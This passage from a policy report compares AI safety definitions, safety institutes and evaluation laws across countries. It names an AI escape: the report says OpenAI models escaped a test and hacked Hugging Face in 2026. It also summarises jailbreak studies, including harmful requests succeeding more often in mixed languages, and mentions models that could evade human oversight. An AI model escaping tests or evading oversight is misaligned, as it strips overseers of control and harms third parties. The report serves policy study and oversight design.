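The wording of official texts is clearer evidence of a difference. The American standards agency NIST treats a system as safe if, under defined conditions, it doesn't endanger "human life, health, property, or the environment". China's 2023 rules on generative AI require an *anquan* assessment of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". An official applying NIST's definition might check whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, while one applying the Chinese rules might check whether it could help to organise a protest.

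Schoch, by contrast, found that American, European and Chinese concepts of AI safety had grown closer. Both findings could be right, since governments can agree that models need assessing before the public uses them and still disagree about which harms to look for.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The prominence of safety has changed across the joint declarations from the international AI summits. Britain called the first summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the AI Safety Summit. The 28 countries that signed its declaration, including the United States and China, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models.

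At Seoul in May 2024, leaders described safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals. Ministers at the same summit were more specific in their statement, naming models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons and models that could evade human oversight. France called its February 2025 summit the AI Action Summit. In the Paris statement, "safe" is one of seven adjectives for the kind of AI the signatories want, along with "open" and "inclusive". The United States and Britain did not sign it. In the declaration from the AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, security and trust form one theme among several, alongside access to AI resources, skills and economic growth.

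Safety has clearly moved from the main subject to one subject among many, but this shift is weaker evidence about national policy than it might seem. The host chooses the theme, and a host government that wants more signatures has to include subjects the new signatories care about. A country could have signed the New Delhi declaration and increased its spending on safety testing in the same month.

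### What silence in a document can prove

A researcher who read only South Korea's AI law would wrongly conclude that the government had ignored catastrophic dangers. Schwab and colleagues found that the law names none. But the Korea AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Assessment*, a web page describing its work, gives two examples of risks that need attention at the national level: models that could help someone develop chemical or biological weapons, and models that could get around human oversight. The institute attributes these examples to "global discussions", and they match the two dangers in the ministers' statement from Seoul.

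If a document does not mention a provision, critics cannot use that text to hold the government to it. The omission is stronger evidence that no such provision exists when researchers have also searched elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues recorded an absence only after searching a jurisdiction's official gazettes, statute databases and ministry websites and consulting an outside expert on the results. They found nothing in force in South Africa that deals specifically with general-purpose AI. The only candidate was a draft national policy, which the government withdrew in April 2026. The search did not cover defence or the courts.

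A deletion is better evidence of a deliberate choice than an omission. If a government discussed dangerous models in its first strategy but not in its second, someone probably decided to remove the subject. If neither strategy mentions it, the drafters may never have considered it.

### Whether safeguards survive adaptation

Most sovereign models with a known origin adapt a foreign open-weight model, and the original's safeguards may not survive intact, though a ministry might assume they do. Developers such as Meta train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Further training on Thai or Norwegian text changes the weights that produce those refusals, and can make the refusals less reliable even if the new text is harmless.

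In *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared national and regional models with the models they were built from. They wrote ten harmful requests on subjects such as crime and self-harm and put each into 75 prompts designed to trick a model into answering, making 750 attempts per model. The attempts succeeded 117 times (15.6 per cent) against Meta's Llama 3. They succeeded roughly two to three times as often against two models built from it, Typhoon from Thailand and a Nordic model from AI Sweden. Neither model's developers had documented any safety measures.

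The comparison doesn't establish why the national model is easier to misuse than the foreign one. If the developers started from a version of Llama 3 that Meta had not yet trained to refuse, they had few safeguards to lose and failed to add enough of their own. The result for users is the same whatever the cause. The test was also narrow, with only ten underlying requests and one method of attack.

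Adaptation did not add much local knowledge. On multiple-choice questions in Thai, Typhoon scored 45.8 per cent and the original Llama 47.1 per cent. On questions in Norwegian, the Nordic model scored 61.4 per cent and Llama 62.4 per cent. Native speakers did find Typhoon's Thai far more fluent than Llama's, and fluency may be what a ministry mostly wants from a chatbot.

A more controlled experiment separates the effect of further training from that of the starting model. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) took six small models already trained to follow instructions. They wrote 1,000 harmless questions and answers in English, translated them into eight other languages, and trained separate copies of each model, each in a single language. They then gave each copy 440 harmful requests, both in English and in the language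 of its new training.

The results varied widely. After training in Portuguese, Google's Gemma-3-4B complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. But after training in languages other than English, it generally complied with fewer harmful requests in English. A ministry that tested only in English might have concluded that its national model had become safer. The smallest Qwen model usually complied with fewer harmful requests after training, perhaps because the training damaged it so much that it answered fewer questions of any kind.

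Hawkins and colleagues tested models with at most four billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and many national models are larger. The larger models they tested changed less in English than the smaller ones. But general ability predicted safety poorly at every size, so a good score on a knowledge test is weak evidence that a model is safe.

Safeguards can also fail when people mix languages, as many do in ordinary speech. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) reports that harmful requests succeeded about 9 per cent of the time in English alone and about 69 per cent when the same requests mixed languages, as many Hindi speakers do with English. The review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes similar results for older OpenAI models and notes that many Africans mix languages in everyday conversation.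 A model could therefore pass safety tests in each of a country's languages and still comply with harmful requests that mix them.

Some of these weaknesses can be repaired with small changes to the model, so they are not a reason to give up on national models. Banerjee and colleagues improved safety in all ten languages they tested by adjusting about 3 per cent of a model's parameters, without reducing its general abilities. But someone has to find the problem first, and a developer whose grant depends on fluency has little reason to look for it.

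### Safety conditions in three national programmes

South Korea's national model project has the best-documented terms. It began in August 2025 with five teams and about 200 billion won ($136 million) of state support, according to The Korea Times (2025). The government eliminates teams in stages and gives the remaining ones more support. After the second stage, in August 2026, it planned to increase their supply of advanced Nvidia chips from 768 to about 1,000.

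Safety counted towards which teams stayed in the competition. In the first stage, a state agency tested the models on mathematics, reasoning, long texts, reliability and safety, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). This benchmark was worth ten points, and the top two teams scored 9.2. The Asia Business Daily's *Government* (2026) reports that the second-stage benchmark was worth 15 points out of 100 and covered general performance, safety and reliability in a Korean setting. If those three counted equally, safety would have been worth five points.

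Five points could matter in a close contest, but a team could lose all of them and make them up elsewhere. Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) reports that the best and worst teams were also five points apart in user ratings. Judges praised LG, one of the three winners, for its attention to safe and trustworthy AI, among other things. News reports of the scoring mention no minimum mark for safety.

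Safety earned teams points, but developing the model independently was a condition of support. In the first round, according to Digital Today, the government refused to recognise models that were merely fine-tuned versions of foreign ones. This rule avoids the problem of safeguards weakening when a model is adapted, but a team that builds a model from scratch has to create all the safeguards itself.

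The Korean government published some results, but they reveal little about safety. It at first withheld the order of the second-stage benchmark scores, then released scores after complaints about a "blind evaluation", according to Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models* (2026). Readers can't tell from a combined benchmark score whether a team did well on safety or offset a poor safety result with good general performance.

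Korea's AI Safety Institute could also test the models separately. By August 2026 it had evaluated 42 models, all already on the market. Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026) found that the country had no procedure for checking a model before release, and that nobody had done so for the national models. The government's first published safety evaluation of a Korean model, in December 2025, was of a model by Kakao, which was not among the project's five teams. According to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025), Kakao's model did better on several safety benchmarks than Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3, both more than a year old.

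Switzerland's Apertus was also built from scratch, and its developers released it openly, so anyone with the skill and computing power can test it. That is an advantage over a closed model, but it leaves testing to volunteers. Schwab and colleagues found no Swiss provision on evaluating general-purpose AI, so any requirement to test would have to come from the funding agreement. CNAS reports that the canton of Ticino has since adapted Apertus to translate confidential documents. A translation tool may not need elaborate tests for dangerous knowledge, but the canton's version is a new model, and test results for the original do not automatically apply to it.

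India's government-backed Sarvam and Param2 models appeared at the New Delhi summit. The country's 2025 AI governance guidelines go further than most, calling for tests of whether people can stop or override a system. Schwab and colleagues found only four provisions on such tests across all 20 jurisdictions, one in India and three in New South Wales. India's guidelines are not binding, but the government could still have required tests through its agreements with the developers. A safety report tied to a payment would be evidence of this.

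The first three tests of substance give different results for the three programmes:

| Programme | Named | Mandated | Resourced |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's national models | Yes, in the scoring | Partly: teams had to take the benchmark, with no known minimum for safety | Partly: a state agency ran the benchmark, but nobody tested the models separately before release |
| Switzerland's Apertus | Not in national rules or guidance | Not by national rules; funding terms unclear | Unclear |
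| India's Sarvam and Param2 | Yes, in national guidelines | Not by the guidelines; funding terms unclear | Unclear |

A useful condition could be simple. For an adapted model, a ministry could require the developer to test the original and adapted versions with the same harmful requests, in English, in the national language and in the mixture of the two that people speak, and to publish the results before the final payment. Hawkins and colleagues ran more than 2,000 evaluations on 357 small models for one academic study, so cost is a weak reason not to run a few dozen.

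The weakness of most national models is a fair argument against testing them for catastrophic abilities. Anyone who wanted help with a biological weapon would do better with a leading foreign model. In August 2026 the strongest Korean entrant scored 47 on a widely used index of ability, against 63 for Anthropic's Claude Opus. The argument does not apply to tests for advice on self-harm, which a weak model can give as readily as a strong one. It will also weaken if governments succeed in catching up. The Korean science ministry is already considering whether to concentrate its money on a single model that could compete with the world's best.

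## What stands behind the name of an AI safety institute

Testing a model for dangerous abilities requires expertise, and since 2023 many governments have given that work to an AI safety institute. The name alone is a poor guide to what a country has. Britain's institute has dozens of researchers and tests models before companies release them. Kenya has belonged to the international network of such institutes since 2024, but in July 2026 its government was still planning to create an institute.

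### How a British taskforce became a model

The British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 to focus its work on the most advanced AI models. It renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit in November. The US government announced an institute at the same summit, and Japan's government set one up in February 2024.

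*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) treats these three as a single type. All are technical bodies inside government that have no regulatory powers and deal with the safety of advanced AI rather than AI policy in general. Their main work is evaluation, which means giving a model many tasks to find out, for example, whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. They also do research, help develop standards, and bring governments, companies and scientists together.

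Araujo and colleagues think this may be the first institutional model of AI governance that different governments have adopted in similar form, and they write that the British process heavily influenced all three institutes. This similarity is better evidence of diffusion than similar headings in two strategies, because few governments would come up with such an unusual body on their own. But Japan's government can't have learned from British results, since the British institute was three months old when Japan set up its own.

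The summits also gave governments a deadline and an audience for announcing institutes. Britain, South Korea and France each announced one around the time they hosted a summit. South Korea's government did so at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and France's announced INESIA on 31 January 2025, less than two weeks before the Paris summit.

At Seoul, ten countries and the European Union signed a statement of intent on AI safety science, and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched a network of institutes. The statement set no specific goals for the network, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The statement also defined an institute's work loosely, as research, testing "and/or" guidance, so a government's institute could qualify without testing anything. Under Elkins and Simmons's strict definition, governments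 that sign such a statement together are coordinating, so what follows does not count as diffusion.

*The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a September 2024 comparison by the Centre for Future Generations, suggests that several governments also set up institutes partly because they were competing to shape international AI governance to their own preferences. A government that mainly wants to take part in an international meeting needs an institute in time for it, even if that institute has no staff.

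The Chinese AI Safety Network was visible mainly from abroad. Araujo and colleagues found that it had an English website but no Chinese one, and relatively little government involvement. They couldn't tell whether the network had contributed to the projects on its website or whether its member organisations would have done them anyway.

### What the institutes had to work with

The best comparable figures come from 2024. Araujo and colleagues took most of theirs from the Centre for Future Generations, so the matching numbers in the two reports amount to one source. On four of the five tests of substance, the bodies differed widely:

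| Jurisdiction | Named | Mandated | Resourced | Used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 2023 | Part of the science ministry; no regulatory powers | Over £100 million at first, with yearly funding promised to 2030; dozens of researchers (2024) | Tests models before and after release |
| United States | 2023 | Part of the standards agency NIST; no law of its own by October 2024 | $10 million for 2024–25; about a dozen staff | Leading developers had promised access (2024) |
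| European Union | 2024, through the AI Office | AI Act; can demand information and impose penalties | €46.5 million to set up the whole office (2024) | Evaluation is one of many duties |
| Japan | 2024 | Part of a government IT agency; no regulatory powers | Unclear (2024) | Works on how to design evaluations |
| South Korea | 2024 | Few details announced by September 2024 | Few details announced by September 2024 | 42 models evaluated by August 2026, all already on the market |
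| Singapore | 2024, using a centre from 2022 | Part of a government media and communications authority | S$50 million in 2022; remainder unknown | Had tested a frontier model for weaknesses by September 2024 |
| Canada | 2024 | Few details announced by September 2024 | C$50 million over five years | Published advice for evaluators in 2026 |
| France | 2024–25 | Coordinates existing bodies; not a new legal body | Unclear (2024) | Published advice for evaluators in 2026 |
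| Kenya | 2025, in its strategy | Draft policy only (July 2026) | No known staff or budget | No known evaluations |
| Germany | June 2026 | Decision of the National Security Council; not a regulator | Existing capacity at two agencies | At work since August 2026 |

Australia's government had joined the network by November 2024 but had not yet announced an institute. India is outside the network. In 2024, Araujo and colleagues noted that people there were discussing AI safety alongside health, education and agriculture, and they wondered whether a second wave of institutes would combine safety with the benefits of AI.

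The Centre for Future Generations describes British funding as more than £100 million in initial investment, plus a commitment to maintain yearly funding at the 2024–25 level until 2030. That is much more than the £100 million until 2030 listed in Araujo and colleagues' table, a figure that is easy to misread as about £14 million a year over seven years.

Other figures overstate what governments spent on evaluation. Singapore's government gave its grant to a centre for digital trust two years before it designated the centre as a safety institute. The EU's €46.5 million came from existing budgets and funded an office that also enforces the AI Act.

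Hiring differed even more. The Centre for Future Generations counted the days from when each body announced its senior leaders. Within 81 days, the British body had recruited people with a combined 50 years of experience at leading AI companies and published its first progress report. Within 74 days, the American institute had hired Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, to lead its work on AI safety. After 104 days, the EU's AI Office still had no head for its safety unit. The European Commission gave the office the role of a safety institute only when the network appeared, and the Centre for Future Generations concludes that the office isn't really one.

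That judgement gives a lot of weight to quick hiring. The AI Office had a legal right to information from developers and could demand a model to test, but in 2024 it was still recruiting testers. The British and American institutes were the best able to test models that year, but they had no such right and had to ask developers for access.

### Whether a test changes anything

An institute without regulatory powers can change a decision only by persuading someone else, such as the developer, a ministry that wants to buy the model or a regulator. It also needs the developer's cooperation to see a model before release. In 2024 Elizabeth Kelly, the director of the American institute, told CSIS that all the leading developers had committed to working with the institute on tests.

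Testers can have different kinds of access to a model. *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 article on the OECD's AI policy website, distinguishes black-box access, in which testers send questions and read the answers, from white-box access, in which they can look inside the model. Testers may also get the model before or after its final training. If a finished model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, a tester who can only ask questions may not be able to tell whether it lacks the knowledge or has it but has learned to refuse. In the second case, a clever prompt might still get the information out.

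An institute that depends on developers has a reason to be tactful. Araujo and colleagues report that critics worry the institutes' close relations with industry might affect their impartiality. In October 2024, companies including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI wrote to Congress asking it to give the American institute a basis in law. They may have valued expert testing by a government body, or they may have preferred voluntary testing to regulation, and their letter is consistent with either motive.

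CSIS offers a hopeful comparison between AI safety institutes and the American agency that crash-tests new cars and rates them out of five stars. Most manufacturers take part willingly and advertise good ratings, because buyers care about safety. An AI institute could influence companies the same way, but only if it publishes results that buyers can understand and compare. A confidential report to the developer might improve a model, but it would not help a ministry choose between models.

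An announcement that an institute tested a model before release shows that the institute was used, but not that the test made a difference, since the developer may have released exactly what it had planned. To tell whether the test mattered, an outsider would need to know what the developer originally planned, what the institute found, and what the developer changed afterwards. Much of this is commercially sensitive, so an institute may have more influence than it can prove, or less than its reputation suggests.

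### Germany: two years from signature to institute

Germany's government signed the Seoul statement in May 2024, but its National Security Council didn't approve an institute until 8 June 2026. According to *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026), the decision implements the Seoul commitment, and the British institute was an inspiration. German researchers had also drawn up their own detailed plan. One of them, Kevin Baum, warns in CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?* against simply building another centre, and wants a structure that connects existing authorities, companies and scientists.

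The Seoul commitment helps explain how officials could justify an institute, but it explains less well why they acted two years later. Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, is a more likely trigger. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic warned that Mythos could find weaknesses in operating systems and delayed its release. The German government at first had no access to it, according to Newswav's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute*. The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute* notes that the British institute had become known for testing models before release.

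If German officials drew a lesson from that contrast, they were learning in Shipan and Volden's sense rather than just imitating, because they could see what the British government got from its institute. The order of events is consistent with this explanation, but it doesn't prove that Mythos caused the decision.

Germany's AI safety institute began as a "virtual" body built around two existing agencies: the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), which covers security, and the Federal Network Agency, the telecoms and energy network regulator, which covers safety. A government spokesperson said in early August that this core was already operating and was in contact with the British and French institutes. The institute officially launched on 31 August, without a photo call, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026).

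Borrowing from existing agencies got the work started within weeks, but it means that the institute, which is supposed to have no regulatory role, is hosted by two agencies that regulate. A developer may hesitate to show an unfinished model to people whose colleagues could later take action against it. Pralle and colleagues report that interest groups want a clear separation for this reason.

The government also hasn't settled what the institute is for. The council's decision seems to concern mainly cybersecurity, but the two agencies together cover more. In a second phase, the government wants the institute to do more, including assessing the opportunities of advanced AI and passing security findings to businesses and civil society. This resembles the second wave that Araujo and colleagues thought possible. Outside proposals would add chemical, biological and nuclear dangers and the loss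 of human control over AI. Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) lists another task, reviewing laws for use in a crisis.

Bitkom, the German digital industry association, wants an AI safety institute to have a narrow mandate focused on new threats to security and sovereignty from frontier models. It argues that other bodies already handle workers' rights, consumer protection, privacy and AI ethics competently. That may be true in Germany, which has many regulators.

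The institute will also have trouble hiring. German law generally stops bodies that depend on federal funding from paying staff more than comparable federal employees, and AI companies pay far more. In *AI Security Institute* (2026), the association Bitkom calls for a law that makes an exception and, later, opens access to classified material. It also wants funding at least equal to the British institute's. Pralle and colleagues discuss another option, a limited company owned by the federal government.

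Money and pay affect how well Germany's AI Security Institute can test. Whether its tests matter depends on what happens when its researchers find a serious risk, which the government hasn't settled, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*. Britain's institute also had an unsettled start, changing its name twice in its first seven months. Open questions don't mean that such a young institute is merely symbolic, though they will look worse if they are still open in 2028.

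### Kenya: a network member without an institute

Kenya joined the network by a different route. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul statement and looked likely to join, but in September 2024 the US government announced that Kenya would be the final initial member, bringing the membership to nine countries and the EU. Kenya was the only African member at the first meeting, held in San Francisco that November. CSIS had described the meeting as a gathering of technical experts, but Kenya had no institute to send them from. KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco* names its representative as Philip Thigo, the president's special envoy for technology.

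The *Kenya AI Strategy* (2025), published in March, lists "Develop a national AI risk and safety institute" as one of three projects under an objective on risk and safety. The government will measure progress on that objective by the number of ethical and safety policies and regulations it adopts. By that measure, it could succeed completely without opening the institute, and any models the institute tested would not count as progress.

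A committee then drafted a national AI policy, which it aimed to finish by June 2026, according to iAfrica. The ministry took comments on the draft for two weeks from 21 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy opened consultation* (2026). Under the draft, a Kenya AI Safety Institute would check high-risk systems for bias, security and compliance with ethical standards before organisations deploy them widely, according to Ogada's *State tightens rules on AI use of Kenyans' data* (2026). Techpoint Africa's *Kenya's draft AI policy is open for public feedback* adds benchmarking, adversarial testing and incident tracking to the planned institute's tasks, and describes the institute as independent.

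The plan grew from one line in 2025 to a list of tasks in 2026, as one would expect if a copied provision were taking hold. But tasks are easy to add to a draft, and the lawyers Issaias and Khaoma (2026) point out in *Kenya's AI governance framework continues to take shape* that the draft policy creates no binding obligations. The government still needs to pass a law or issue an order that gives the institute its powers, then hire people. No staff, budget or published evaluation is publicly known.

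*Kenya's Efforts in AI and Implementation Plan of the Kenyan National AI*, an article from CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, reports that the Kenyan government has allocated $1.19 billion to its national AI strategy up to 2030, half of it for infrastructure. An institute costing $10 million a year would use about 4 per cent of that over five years. If the money is actually available, Kenya lacks an institute because of its priorities or difficulty finding specialists, more than because of the cost.

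Kenya's government has been active in AI safety diplomacy. In September 2026 it was working with Australia, Britain and other countries on a declaration about cooperation on AI safety, according to Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026). The initiative particularly emphasizes protecting children, a focus that followed talks between the Kenyan and French presidents. The Standard reports that the British High Commissioner has also highlighted the two countries' partnership on AI safety. Kenyan officials may have got the idea of an institute from these contacts, which also show that a government can gain standing in this field before it has tested a model.

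Kenya's planned institute would have a broader remit than the first-wave institutes, which concentrate on the most advanced models. It would examine high-risk systems in general, for bias as well as security. That suits a country that uses AI in lending and medical diagnosis but doesn't build frontier models. To do this work, the institute would need powers over Kenyan banks, hospitals and ministries more urgently than early access to frontier models.

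### What the network has produced

The network has changed its name since 2024 and now focuses on how to measure what AI models can do. Its members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The United States was the first chair, and Britain is coordinating the network in 2026.

Members met in San Diego in late 2025 to look for common ground, and UK AISI published the results in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The members agreed, among other things, that evaluators should state in advance what they are testing for, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and make the main findings understandable to non-specialists. They also agreed that evaluations should consider different languages and cultures, since safeguards may not work equally well everywhere.

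The network completed its first best-practice guidance in July 2026, when members met in Seoul. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers how to define an evaluation's purpose, choose suitable benchmarks, make results comparable and get a model to perform as well as it can. It is mainly for third-party evaluators, who don't work for the developer or, in most cases, for a government.

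Differences in how institutes test a model can reverse the result. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of completing a hacking task on each attempt. An institute that gives it one attempt will probably report that it failed. An institute that allows ten independent attempts has a 65 per cent chance of seeing at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If neither reports the number of attempts, two governments could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

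Guidance of this kind is useful to anyone who tests models. It is also easy for a government to endorse, because it doesn't require anyone to run a test. It doesn't specify what a government should do about a bad result either. British and American officials had promised more demanding cooperation in 2024, including joint tests of publicly available models, staff exchanges and shared sets of evaluations. Joint tests show whether two institutes get the same result from the same model, which agreement on principles can't show.

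### Whether small institutes add anything

Galdon Clavell and Magaard object to the institutes partly because of their size. They put the average budget at $10 million and the average staff at a few dozen, and point out that only Kenya and Singapore represent the Global South in the network. Their complaint that the institutes ignore systems already in use is slightly overstated, since the British and South Korean institutes evaluate models after release. But it is fair about systems like the child-welfare one, which the original design left out. The Kenyan draft would close part of that gap.

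A more general objection is that a dozen small institutes will repeat one another's work. If five of them run the same tests on the same model, four will mostly confirm what the first found. Developers also may not want to give a dozen governments early access to their models. Some told the Centre for Future Generations that they chose to work with the British institute because it did the best work, which leaves a newcomer with little to offer them.

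The usual reply is that institutes can specialise. *AI Safety Institutes* suggests dividing the work by region or subject, and there are early signs of this. The members left five questions open after San Diego, and by July 2026 three institutes had each published an answer to one. Singapore's institute covered how to test whole systems and not just models, Canada's covered what evaluators should disclose, and France's covered what to test first when resources are short. The French paper advises evaluators to first ask which decision their work will inform and which results would change it.

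Three short papers on method are modest evidence, since writing one costs far less than running a testing programme. The case for specialising by language is stronger, because safeguards that hold in English can fail in other languages. A Kenyan team that tested models in Kiswahili and in the mixed speech of Nairobi could find faults that a much larger British team would miss. It could test open-weight models, which many sovereign AI programmes use, without anyone's permission.

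Small institutes can also help their own governments understand other people's results. A ministry that receives a British report on a new model needs someone who can tell whether the findings apply to the version it is about to buy.

But specialisation requires institutes to share their findings, and the most important ones are often the hardest to share because they may contain a company's secrets or instructions that would help an attacker. Some institutes also work under national security rules that don't apply to others. A government that relies on a partner to test for biological risks may learn only that the partner is concerned. If a ministry in one country delayed a purchase because of another country's evaluation, that would be good evidence that the division of labour works.

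## Whether legal duties to evaluate AI models spread

A safety institute without legal powers has to ask developers for access to their models, but a law can require developers to give access and to run their own tests. The European Union, China, South Korea and three American states have passed laws on the safety of AI models, but the laws require different things, and some don't strictly require a test.

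### Four duties that are easy to confuse

A law can require a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities or failures, disclose the results publicly or to a regulator, give outside testers access, or withhold a model that fails. It can impose any of these duties without the others. If a law requires only testing and reporting, a company could find that its model helps people make nerve agents, report this, and still release the model.

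| Jurisdiction | Test | Publish or report | Admit outside testers | Hold back a model that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes | Report to the Commission | The Commission can demand access | The Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn |
| South Korea | Yes, above a compute threshold | Report to the ministry | No | No automatic ban |
| Japan | No | No | No | No |
| China | Yes, for many public services | Report to the regulator | Regulators can inspect | In practice, no public launch without registration |
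| California | Only as the developer's own plan promises | Publish plans and reports; report serious incidents | No | No |
| New York (from 2027) | Much as in California | Much as in California, with 72 hours to report incidents | No | No |

The EU's duties are the most complete. Since 2 August 2025 the AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties a year later. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Commission's AI Office first requests documents and can evaluate the model itself if they aren't enough. It can then require the provider to reduce a risk or take the model off the market.

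The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

A voluntary code of practice sets out the details. It calls for independent evaluators in many cases and commits developers not to proceed with a model whose risks are unacceptable. Developers largely set their own criteria for acceptable risk, so the Commission's power to have a model withdrawn is the stronger safeguard.

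South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, includes safety duties for frontier AI. The EU's and California's duties had started earlier, but officials called South Korea's a world first, according to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026). Developers of the largest models must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life. They must also submit the results, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), a negligible amount for a large company.

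Since August 2023, China's rules on generative AI have covered services offered to the public that could shape opinion or mobilise people, whatever the size of the model. The provider must carry out a security assessment and register with the regulator, which can suspend a service that breaks the rules. A 2024 technical standard sets an unusually concrete test, in which a model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse. China has the strongest version of the duty to hold back a model, but most of the standard's categories concern forbidden or discriminatory content, so a model could pass and still be able to help a hacker.

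Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 imposes no penalties and no duty to test AI models. It calls on companies to cooperate with government policy and lets the government investigate problems and give advice.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, mostly requires disclosure. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model above the compute threshold and have annual revenue over $500 million. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and publish a report on each new frontier model. According to the California Assembly's analysis, the bill sets no standard for the contents of these documents and requires developers only to explain "whether and how" they assess such risks. A developer that commits to testing its models must therefore do so, but the law does not require that commitment. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per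 violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

The legislature dropped the bill's requirement for independent audits, and *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry. Legislators also raised the revenue threshold. An earlier California Assembly analysis shows that they first set it at $100 million to avoid overburdening small start-ups.

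New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor removed this ban and brought the act much closer to California's law.

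New York's and California's laws still differ. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that New York's allows 72 hours to report an incident and, unlike California's, does not protect whistleblowers. Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety plans and incident reports.

California's SB 53 is the clearest case of these laws spreading. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify* that it inspired the frameworks in New York and Illinois. That is only partly right for New York, whose legislature passed its bill three months before California's governor signed SB 53. The later amendments to New York's bill are better evidence of Californian influence, and they spread a duty to disclose.

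### Enforcement so far

No developer is yet publicly known to have been fined under these laws for failing to evaluate an advanced model. In Europe, this is partly because of timing and partly by choice. The European Commission says the AI Office prefers "technical compliance dialogues" with providers and will use its powers where these prove insufficient. The talks may well change how companies test their models, but outsiders can't see whether they do.

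South Korea's government promised not to fine anyone for at least the first year. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says companies need the time to prepare, and offers them advice and help paying for assessments.

California's AI safety law, SB 53, did not cover a serious incident in 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state said the hack did not meet the law's threshold for reporting, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A break-in that hurts no one can therefore fall outside that definition, even though a regulator would want that kind of warning.

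OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but then asked California to strengthen it, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). In November 2026 the governor's office published proposals that would add the missing duties. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) calls for independent testing throughout training and deployment, and for state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. California has also passed laws to set up independent verification organisations and a register of AI auditors, who could carry out the required testing. The proposals still need legislation, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly in January, according to *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026).

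These events fit the idea that a weak provision can grow stronger. SB 53 gave critics a definition to criticize and the state an office to receive reports. But the pressure for change came from a hack that the law did not cover, so California might have ended up with the same rules without SB 53.

### Where the thresholds came from

The compute thresholds in several of these laws help trace influence. No finding in computer science shows that a model becomes dangerous at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations, so two governments that choose the same threshold have probably read the same texts.

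The 10²⁶ threshold appeared in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report on models trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations". The definition in SB 53, which the National Law Review reproduces, uses exactly the same words. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, eight months before California enacted SB 53. An earlier California bill, vetoed in 2024, combined a compute threshold with a test of training cost, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*.

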